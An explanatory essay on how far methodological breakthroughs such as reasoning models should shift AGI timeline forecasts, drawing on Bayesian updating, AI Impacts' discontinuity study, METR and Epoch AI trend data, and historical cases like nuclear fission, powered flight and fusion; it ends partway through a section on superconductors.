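# How much should a methodological breakthrough shift expectations about AI timelines?

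## What is a methodological breakthrough, and how can it change a timeline?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a defined level of ability. The level that attracts the most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Forecasters revise their timelines as evidence comes in, sometimes after a new method succeeds. Judging how large such a revision should be requires knowledge of AI, along with some probability theory and history of technology.

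A recent case is o3, which OpenAI presented in December 2024. It is a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained through rewards for successful attempts (reinforcement learning) to work through a problem at length before answering. The ARC Prize organisation tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and test whether a system can adapt to unfamiliar tasks. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation, although OpenAI had trained this version on three quarters of the test's public training puzzles. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts that short AGI timelines then spread widely in the AI world before opinion shifted back. During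 2025, the AGI forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, moved later, from July 2031 to November 2033.

### Methods, scale-ups and results

A methodological breakthrough is a new way of doing something that changes what people can achieve or how fast their results improve. Reasoning training fits this definition, at least if ARC Prize is right about o3's scores on the ARC-AGI test: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." François Chollet, who created the test, has since pointed to GPT-4.5, which was far larger than its predecessors but, The Decoder reports, scored only about 10%.

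The modern series of such methods began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition system whose success drew the field to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, followed in 2017. By 2020 researchers had found scaling laws, regular curves relating a model's performance to its size, data and computation. Companies spent the next few years training ever larger transformers to predict the next word. They then used human feedback to turn these models into helpful assistants, and from September 2024 they released reasoning models. Much of the progress in between came from smaller changes. The computation needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance has fallen by a factor of roughly three each year, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes efficiency gains of this kind largely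 to many incremental improvements and only in small part to breakthroughs like the transformer.

A scale-up, meaning a larger run of an existing method, can look just like a breakthrough from outside. When Anthropic introduced its Mythos model in 2026, the company's own capabilities index showed about six months of progress in three months. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, thinks size is the most likely explanation, since Mythos was reportedly about five times as large as the previous generation. Over the next two months the pace seemed to fall back to its old rate, as one would expect if Anthropic had simply trained a very big model earlier than usual. Wiblin infers this slowdown from only two data points, two months apart.

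In practice, it is hard to separate new methods from scaling, because a new method often gives companies something new to scale. Reasoning models improved partly because they reasoned better and partly because they had much longer to think. 80,000 Hours attributed more than two thirds of the gain to thinking time and concluded that costs would soon slow progress. Wiblin, who had made that argument, has since partly withdrawn it because an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that AI's cost on one set of software tasks had stayed at about 3% of a human's.

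A striking result also differs from a methodological breakthrough. Mathematics had several striking results in 2026. In September OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that this motion can develop a singularity in finite time. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs.

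These proofs show what the systems can do, but not how they became able to do it. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing a "step change in performance" in the internal model whose agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in about 88 hours. A step change could come from a new method, a larger run of an old one, or both. An earlier result, from May, seems to have involved no new method. An ordinary language model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry by working through the possible lines of attack until one succeeded. Speaking in July, before the two larger proofs, Wiblin said he found this result impressive but had not changed his timeline, because he already expected AI to excel at mathematics.

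### A timeline is a distribution

A timeline is a probability distribution over dates, though people often quote it as a single year. It means little unless the forecaster says which event is being forecast. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give an example from a large survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The first date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and the second was 48 years earlier.

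Even when the milestone is fixed, a median leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave a full probability distribution for that date, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

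| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts differ by five months at the early end, a little over two years at the median and forty years at the late end. News could bring Lifland's late dates forward by decades while barely changing his estimate for 2027.

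Timelines also change without any new method. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, list mostly newer models and a faster measured trend as the reasons. A larger revision followed in November, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

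### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory has a standard rule for how far evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. If they judge that a breakthrough was twice as likely to occur if AGI arrives by 2035 than if it does not, the ratio is two and the odds double to 0.5, a probability of 33%. With a ratio of five, the odds rise to 1.25, or 56%. A ratio of one leaves the probability unchanged, and a ratio below one lowers it.

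How much a breakthrough should change a forecast depends on the forecaster's starting probability and what they had already assumed. A likelihood ratio of two raises a probability of 5% to just under 10%, and one of 50% to 67%. A forecaster whose 20% estimate assumed that a method like reasoning training would appear by about 2024 had less to revise when it did.

The same 13-percentage-point rise in the chance of AGI by 2035 can move the median by very different amounts, depending on how the remaining probability is spread over later years. Suppose the person at 20% had spread the other 80% evenly over the eighty years after 2035. Raising the 20% to 33% would move their median from 2065 to 2055. If they had spread the 80% evenly over only the twenty years after 2035, the same update would move their median by just two and a half years, from mid-2043 to the end of 2040.

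Under this rule, how much to update depends on the ratio of an event's chances in the two worlds, not on how surprising the event is. An event with a 4% chance in one world and a 2% chance in the other has a ratio of two, and so does an event with chances of 80% and 40%. The Riemann proof surprised people. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. People still disagree about what the proof implies for AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, regards it as the warning sign that people had named in advance for dangerously advanced AI, which amounts to a high ratio. Williams also considers the possibility that the skill involved does not extend far beyond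 mathematics and coding. In that case the proof was nearly as likely in a world where AGI is decades off as in one where it is near, and the ratio is close to one.

### What a breakthrough may reveal

Choosing a likelihood ratio requires some view of what we can learn from the breakthrough. There are at least four possibilities, and each affects a timeline differently.

If AGI depends on several advances, a new method may supply one of them, leaving fewer still to be made. ARC Prize interpreted o3 as this kind of advance. In its view, earlier language models held plenty of knowledge but could not recombine it when they met a new kind of task, while OpenAI's reasoning models could. How much sooner AGI would arrive as a result depends on which other advances are still missing.

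A methodological breakthrough may show that progress will be faster from now on. According to Wiblin, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks, has risen two to three times as fast since reasoning models arrived, though he adds that other ways of analyzing the data show less acceleration. A lasting increase in pace shortens a timeline far more than a one-off jump. If thirty years of work remain at the old pace, a jump equal to three years of progress leaves twenty-seven years, while doubling the pace leaves fifteen.

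A breakthrough can also show that a supposed obstacle was not real. In late 2025 many people in the industry thought AI agents would be of little use until models could keep learning on the job, or until researchers made some other major design change. Then Claude Opus 4.5 made agents useful for programming, although Wiblin could see no progress on those problems. This evidence came from scaling and more reinforcement learning, but a new method can have the same effect. Anyone who had allowed a decade for overcoming the obstacle should move some of that probability earlier, but not all of it, because an agent that handles well-specified coding tasks might still need to learn on the job before it could do everything a person can.

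Finally, a breakthrough is a reason to think that further breakthroughs are somewhat more likely. 80,000 Hours describes AI companies as scaling one technique until the returns diminish and then finding another, and asks whether they can do it "for the fourth or fifth time".

One event can provide several of these kinds of evidence, and it is easy to count the same benchmark score twice, once as a completed step and again as a sign of how fast progress is. An event can also lengthen timelines. Many people had hoped that training models on mathematics and code would also make them good at messier work. When that largely didn't happen in 2025, a senior employee at one AI company told 80,000 Hours that his timeline had lengthened because a plausible route to very rapid progress had closed.

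### Judging an update

Over-updating means changing a belief by more than the evidence available at the time warranted, and under-updating means changing it by less. The outcome is a poor test of either. Someone who raised their probability of AGI by 2035 from 20% to 33% still saw a 67% chance that it would not arrive by then. Reaching 2035 without AGI would not show that the change was too large, nor would AGI arriving in 2030 show that it was too small. The evidence may have only weakly indicated what would happen, or unforeseeable later developments may have decided the outcome.

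The o3 result shows how to apply the standard in practice. On the day, a careful reader could learn from ARC Prize's post that OpenAI had trained the model on puzzles from the test's public set, and that a large combination of low-compute programs could already score 81% on the private set. Both were reasons for a smaller update. The reader could not have known that the o3 OpenAI released the following April would be a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested, so it would be unfair to fault anyone for missing it. The date of a forecast matters for the same reason. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists a score of 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the time of the forecasts, and 24% after o3. The median forecast for the end of the year was 40%, which is a much bolder prediction if the starting score is 2% than if it is 24%.

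A group's forecasts can be judged by many outcomes taken together. If events that the group rates at 10% keep happening half the time, it is doing something wrong, even if it can explain each miss. But the record has to follow the same people. As *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out, an average forecast can move simply because different people are forecasting, even if no individual has changed their mind.

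## How often does a new method make progress jump or speed up?

A forecaster who hears of a breakthrough can start by asking how often new methods have changed the course of a technology in the past, and by how much. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to answer this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it kept extending until 2020. By then the investigation covered 38 trends (37 in one passage of the write-up), from bridge spans to chess programs.

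### Measuring jumps in years

The researchers began with inventions that might have caused abrupt progress, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each one, they looked for historical data on a measure it could have changed, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. They then calculated how many years early each new record came, based on the previous rate of progress. In their example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year when a new development took it to 800. At the old rate, that increase would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the new record came 95 years early.

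The group counts a jump of more than ten years as a discontinuity and one of more than a hundred as large. It calls a jump robust if the researchers judge that the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend. Sixty-three events caused discontinuities, but only ten caused large, robust ones. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in a given year, or roughly 2% over two decades. These jumps accounted for about 14% of total progress.

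### How the jumps happened

Nuclear weapons put explosive power for a given weight about 7,000 years ahead of its previous trend. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT to about twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a previously untapped source of energy, far more concentrated than any chemical. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, which left little room for weaker early versions that might have filled the gap. However, AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were more cost-effective than conventional explosives.

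The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner, a jump of about 350 years on one of the group's measures. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, a speed that the best liners averaged only around 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic record, until their range reached the necessary 1,600 miles or so and all of that improvement showed up in the record at once. Someone who had charted the speed and range of aircraft could have seen the jump coming.

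Superconductors carry current without resistance when cold enough. The highest temperature at which any known material did so had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at about 30 kelvin, which surprised physicists because the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much warmer. The following year a related ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of trend, and the record then began to rise by 5.7 kelvin a year. The discovery had given researchers a family of materials to search, so in this case the jump was a reason to expect more progress soon.

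Several famous inventions caused no robust jump. Syphilis deaths in the United States fell steeply around the time of penicillin, but they fell fastest slightly before the drug could have been in wide use. An older drug already worked about as well for patients who took it, and penicillin's main advantage was being much less unpleasant. After the printing press was invented, book production in Western Europe exceeded its trend by no more than it had in some nearby centuries.

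AlexNet, the system that drew AI researchers to deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and that trend was based on just two years of results. AlexNet's error rate also doesn't capture most of its importance, which lay in what researchers did next. Requiring a method to be ten years ahead of the trend is very demanding in a field where the leading method has changed every few years.

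### Jumps and growth rates

The printing press did have a clear effect on the growth rate. The time it took for book production to double fell from 104 years to 43. AI Impacts found similar changes elsewhere:

| Measure | Rate before | Rate after | Development at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest superconducting temperature | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | Ceramic superconductor, 1987 |
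| Aircraft speed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | Fairey Delta 2 jet, 1956 |
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | First jet-propelled vehicle |

Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate. In fourteen of the fifteen, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. This suggests that a discontinuity may be the first sign of a faster trend.

Of the 15 trends that had a speed-up, 14 had one that came with a jump, but a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know how often jumps lead to speed-ups. Twenty trends had at least one jump, and in 14 of those a jump and a speed-up coincided. But most of the 20 had several jumps, 88 in all, and the researchers' count establishes only that at least 14 of these came with a speed-up. Some of the overlap is also due to how the researchers measured jumps. When a trend steepens and data points are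 sparse, the first point on the new path will look like a jump from the old one.

Some jumps did not lead to further progress. The *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and apparently nobody built a larger one for forty years.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers picked trends that they thought likely to contain jumps, so their rates are closer to an upper bound than to an average for technology. Much of the older data is unreliable. The results also depend on the shape of trend the researchers assumed. British warship tonnage had eleven discontinuities when compared with a linear or exponential trend, but none when compared with a steeper, hyperbolic one. Assuming a hyperbolic trend also shrinks the *Great Eastern*'s lead from about 400 years to 11 or 13. Finally, the researchers based the link between jumps and growth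 rates on a quick look at the data and thought someone should check it.

Discontinuities were also more common in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Building one enormous ship is easier than making shipping as a whole much better. AGI would require good performance across nearly all cognitive work, which makes it more like the other 22 trends. The study's two AI trends, chess ratings and ImageNet errors, had no discontinuities.

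### What a jump or a speed-up does to a date

Suppose a target is six doublings away on some measure of AI ability, and each doubling takes seven months, so the target is 42 months away. A one-off gain of one doubling cuts the wait to 35 months. If the doubling time falls to four months instead, the wait drops to 24 months.

The jump saves seven months however distant the target is, while the saving from a faster rate grows with the distance. For a target only two doublings away, the jump would save seven months and the faster rate six. The saving from a faster rate also depends on how long that rate lasts. If the doubling time went back to seven months after a year, the six doublings would take 33 months, only two months less than with the jump.

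Early on, it is hard to know whether a new method has made progress jump or speed up. If each doubling now takes four months, it takes more than nine months for progress to get one full doubling ahead of the old trend. Until then, a speed-up that will eventually save a year and a half looks smaller than a jump that will save seven months.

### How much AI progress comes from a few methods?

Researchers often measure progress in AI methods by the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used data on hundreds of past models to estimate that this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a total gain of 22,000-fold. Its main statistical model assumed that new methods help equally at every scale. Allowing new methods to change how steeply performance improves with model size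 and data made little difference.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a different conclusion when they tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They took a small transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much extra computation the model needed. Most replacements increased the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Even after adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models.

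They found much of the rest by comparing transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the design that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew as they required better performance and so used more computation, rising from about 8-fold to 29-fold in the experiments. They extrapolated to an advantage of about 77-fold for the computing budgets of 2017 and about 350-fold for those of 2023.

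Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where gains that multiply can be added up, the move to transformers accounts for 72% of it, and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data accounts for another 16%. They conclude that progress has been "more punctuated" than a smooth exponential would suggest, which conflicts with Genewein and colleagues' view that most of the gains were incremental.

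The 72% figure is uncertain, though. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), so the figures for 2023 extrapolate to vastly larger models. A small error in the estimate of how fast the transformer's advantage grows would change them a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, and LSTMs might have done better with similar effort.

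If the result is roughly right, we can't credit progress to methods alone or to spending alone. The computation used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, some of what looks like a steady supply of new ideas may be the growing benefit of one idea from 2017 as companies spent more. The same spending on LSTMs would have produced much less progress. The result also implies that early tests can badly understate a method's value. Anyone who judged the transformer by small models would have seen an 8-fold gain and had little reason to expect a 350-fold gain at larger scales.

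*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this finding and illustrates it with two simple models. C is the capability of an AI system, A the quality of the available algorithms and T the computation used for training:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms always help in the top equation, but in the bottom one, an extreme case, they help only while there is enough computation to use them. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scales because their computing budgets were growing. In that case, researchers with flat budgets might have found methods that did more for small models, and a slowdown in spending would hurt progress less than the bottom equation implies.

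### Did reasoning training speed AI up?

The analysis by Gundlach and colleagues ends in 2023, before the first reasoning models. They cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the switch to reasoning helped as much as a tenfold increase in training computation, though reasoning models cost more to run. At historical rates, growth in computation and efficiency together produces a tenfold gain in a little under one year.

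Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change in pace by fitting eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and checking how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. It found that progress had sped up on three measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning line was steeper, as Wiblin noted, and also started higher.

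Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its capabilities index grows by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for earlier models. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was almost five points above the older one. That initial jump equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the old trend would have been, and faster growth accounted for roughly three quarters of that gap.

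An earlier analysis seems to fit this story less well. Epoch AI dated the speed-up in the index to April 2024, with a 90% range from March 2023 to August 2024, which is entirely before the first reasoning model came out. The mismatch may be an artefact of the method. The earlier analysis used two lines that had to meet, so it couldn't show a jump, and a jump in September 2024 would have made the turning point appear earlier. The newer reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the older trend in about February 2024.

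Even with the dates settled, timing cannot show whether the new method or higher spending caused the faster progress. Epoch points out that within a few months companies began using more reinforcement learning, letting models write out their reasoning, and devoting more computation to each answer. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a closer comparison. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on its existing model V3, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 took less than 20% more total training computation. V3 scored 133 on the index. R1, released less than a month later, scored almost 140, a gain that would have taken about a year at the old rate. R1 used more computation to answer, which explains part of the gain, but DeepSeek did not need much more computation for training.

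That comparison is fairly strong evidence that the method caused the jump. The cause of the faster growth since then is less clear. It could partly reflect companies putting a growing share of their computation into reinforcement learning, which they can do only until it makes up most of the total. In that case, the speed-up would be temporary, like the one-year case above.

Epoch's fourth measure, WeirdML, is weak evidence that the method affected the pace as well. It gives models five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools, and progress on it has not sped up. Epoch suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If extra spending were improving every ability, progress on WeirdML would probably have sped up too. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a change in pace would be hard to detect.

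### The time-horizon trend

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group measures the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results and finds the task length, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

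In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. The pace since 2024 has been much faster. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time for that period fell from 109 days to 89. Part of that drop came from the change in tasks, which lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Epoch dates the speed-up in this measure to October 2024, a month after the first reasoning models came out.

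The trend seems more reliable than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although one plausible kind of error could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong.

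METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

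We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, because it works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch's accelerating measures also mostly cover programming and mathematics. The evidence that a method caused the speed-up is therefore also a reason to doubt that the speed-up extends to tasks that no computer can check, which AGI would have to handle. Later acceleration may have another cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up since October 2025 to AI's help with research.

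A new method can also matter by keeping progress on its existing trend, without causing a jump or a speed-up. Thomas Kwa (2026), in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, thinks that finding one or two more things to scale up could keep progress going. If a new method arrived just as the old ones stopped producing gains, the trend line wouldn't change, but the method would shorten the timeline of anyone who had expected progress to stall.

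## Which breakthroughs outside AI were overestimated or underestimated?

AI Impacts measured how far inventions exceeded earlier trends, but not what people at the time expected of them. Experts underestimated nuclear energy and powered flight, but overestimated controlled fusion, high-temperature superconductors and the sequencing of the human genome, or expected results from them too soon.

### Nuclear energy

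Physicists had known since the early 1900s that atoms hold far more energy than any chemical fuel. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and newspapers predicted boundless energy. Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, replied in a speech in September 1933 that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy was "talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) shows that he limited this claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". The wire report printed two days later in the Ashburton Guardian, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), left out that qualification.

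Rutherford's reasoning was sound for the method he had in mind. Each split lithium nucleus released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. With protons of one million electron volts each, experimenters would have to put in about six million times as much energy as they got out. In January 1936 the physicist Niels Bohr said that the goal seemed more remote the more people learned about nuclear reactions. That same month Rutherford said that slow neutrons, which were surprisingly good at transforming nuclei, might offer a way forward if someone could produce them using little energy.

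Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist whom the moonshine speech had irritated, was already thinking about neutrons. If an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction would sustain itself. He applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934 and spent years looking for a suitable element. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls giving up and asking the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. He wrote that letter on 21 December 1938, the same month that chemists in Berlin found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. The uranium nucleus was splitting in two, which physicists soon named fission.

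Szilard reasoned that the two fragments would contain too many neutrons for their size and would release some. Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter on neutrons, responded with "Nuts!" and put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it means "we may die of it". Szilard and Fermi disagreed partly about the physics and partly about what to do. Szilard wanted to keep the research secret, while Fermi thought the cautious course was to play down the possibility.

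The outcome alone cannot show that 10% was too low. But Szilard's argument about the fragments was available to anyone in January 1939. Robert Oppenheimer had just argued that fission was impossible, yet within minutes of seeing the evidence for it, he suggested that it should release neutrons. In March, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon.

Bohr had meanwhile worked out that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. In April he told colleagues that nobody could expect to separate enough of it: "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb." Then in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, not tons. Fermi's team started the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942. The United States spent about two billion dollars and used two atomic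 bombs in August 1945, twelve years after the moonshine speech.

Before fission was discovered, experts misjudged whether nuclear energy was feasible at all, and they could hardly have done better. Badash and colleagues point out that even the optimists hoped to make known processes more efficient, and nobody expected a nucleus to break into large pieces. After the discovery, experts mainly misjudged timing. Most physicists in 1939 thought a bomb was too distant to matter in the coming war. Bohr was roughly right about the effort required, but he didn't expect any country to make that effort. Even Szilard thought a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane.

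### Powered flight

Orville and Wilbur Wright made the first powered flights on 17 December 1903. Two years earlier, in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb explained why he did not expect a machine that could carry a person. Doubling every dimension of an aircraft makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. This favors small machines, so Newcomb predicted that the first successful one would "carry nothing heavier than an insect". He thought anything larger would need a new metal or a new force of nature. Like Rutherford, he did not rule out a breakthrough. In an October 1903 article quoted by Today in Science History, he thought it quite likely that people would discover natural forces in the twentieth century that let them fly between continents.

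Octave Chanute, an engineer who had influenced the Wrights, knew better than almost anyone what they had done. In a paper he read thirteen days after their flight, Chanute (1904) praised it and listed uses for aircraft, including military scouting, sport and, in special cases, mail. But he made the same scaling argument as Newcomb and concluded that flying machines "are not to be thought of as commercial carriers". He also thought they could not carry enough fuel for long journeys. In 1919 an aircraft crossed the Atlantic nonstop, and an airline began daily passenger flights between London and Paris. By 1936 the DC-3 was carrying 21 passengers at a time.

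The scaling law is correct, but it compares aircraft of the same design flying at the same speed. Lift grows with wing area and also with the square of speed:

lift ∝ area × speed²

Doubling an aircraft's dimensions multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. Lift is proportional to wing area times the square of speed, so the larger aircraft can support its weight by flying about 41% faster. Better engines made that speed possible. Chanute mentioned that higher speeds would help, but thought they would not help enough.

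Newcomb misjudged whether flight was feasible. Chanute accepted that it was, but misjudged how much it would change. Even after the Wrights showed that a person could fly, he kept the assumptions that made large aircraft look impractical. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, one reason Americans doubted reports of the flights was that eminent scientists had explained in print why such flights were impossible.

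Some people who did believe expected too much too soon. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of January 1908, Wilbur recalled that three aviators in France had predicted two years earlier that people there would surpass the brothers within three months. He had predicted that an independent solution would take at least five years. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909, long after the three months but sooner than Wilbur's estimate would suggest. By then, however, French builders had watched Wilbur fly.

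### Controlled fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as the Sun and hydrogen bombs do. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that "a method will be found" to control it "within the next two decades", as quoted by Gateway House. Time's *The Atomic Future* turned this into a prediction of useful electric power by 1975. Some scientists at the conference thought Bhabha highly optimistic, but he insisted that he was being conservative and reminded his audience that Fermi's first reactor had started up less than fifteen years earlier.

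Three years later Cockcroft, by then the director of Britain's Harwell laboratory, told 400 reporters that a machine called ZETA had heated hydrogen gas to five million degrees and produced neutrons, a sign of fusion. When reporters pressed him, he said he was 90% sure that fusion had taken place, according to ITER's *Back to the future*. The Daily Mail promised "Unlimited fuel for millions of years", ITER's *Sixty years ago* reports. Even the scientific journal Nature congratulated the researchers on "the successful control of the thermonuclear reaction", in an editorial that Brian Austin quotes.

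In May 1958 the British scientists withdrew the claim. The neutrons had come from instabilities in the hot gas, an effect that researchers had already seen in earlier machines. Hendry and Lawson write in the opening pages of *Fusion research in the UK 1945 1960* that the excitement of the research overrode the judgement of the people in charge.

Cockcroft's forecast of when fusion would supply electricity was more careful than the headlines. Time's *Toward H Power* quotes him as saying it could not take less than ten years and might take fifty, with "twenty plus" the most reasonable guess. Fifty years later, in 2008, there was still no fusion power station. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California became the first laboratory to get more energy from a fusion fuel pellet than its lasers delivered to it, but the lasers drew roughly a hundred times as much energy from the grid as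 the pellet released.

Bhabha's prediction was more accurate than his reputation suggests. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considers it true in some sense, because by 1975 researchers had confined gas at about twelve million degrees in tokamaks, ring-shaped magnetic chambers, and had detected neutrons from it. Nearly everyone was right that fusion was feasible. The mistake was underestimating the work needed to get from a first reaction to a power station. Fission was a misleading precedent because a chain reaction sustains itself at ordinary temperatures once enough suitable material is in place, whereas a fusion reactor has to hold gas at more than a hundred million degrees.

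### High-temperature superconductors

The ceramic superconductors of 1987 worked when cooled with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin and is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors required. That March, physicists packed a session of the American Physical Society in New York that ran past three in the morning and became known as the Woodstock of physics. Scientists and reporters discussed power lines that lose no energy, levitating trains and much smaller motors. In July President Reagan announced at a federal conference on the materials' commercial uses an eleven-point plan to help American companies develop them.

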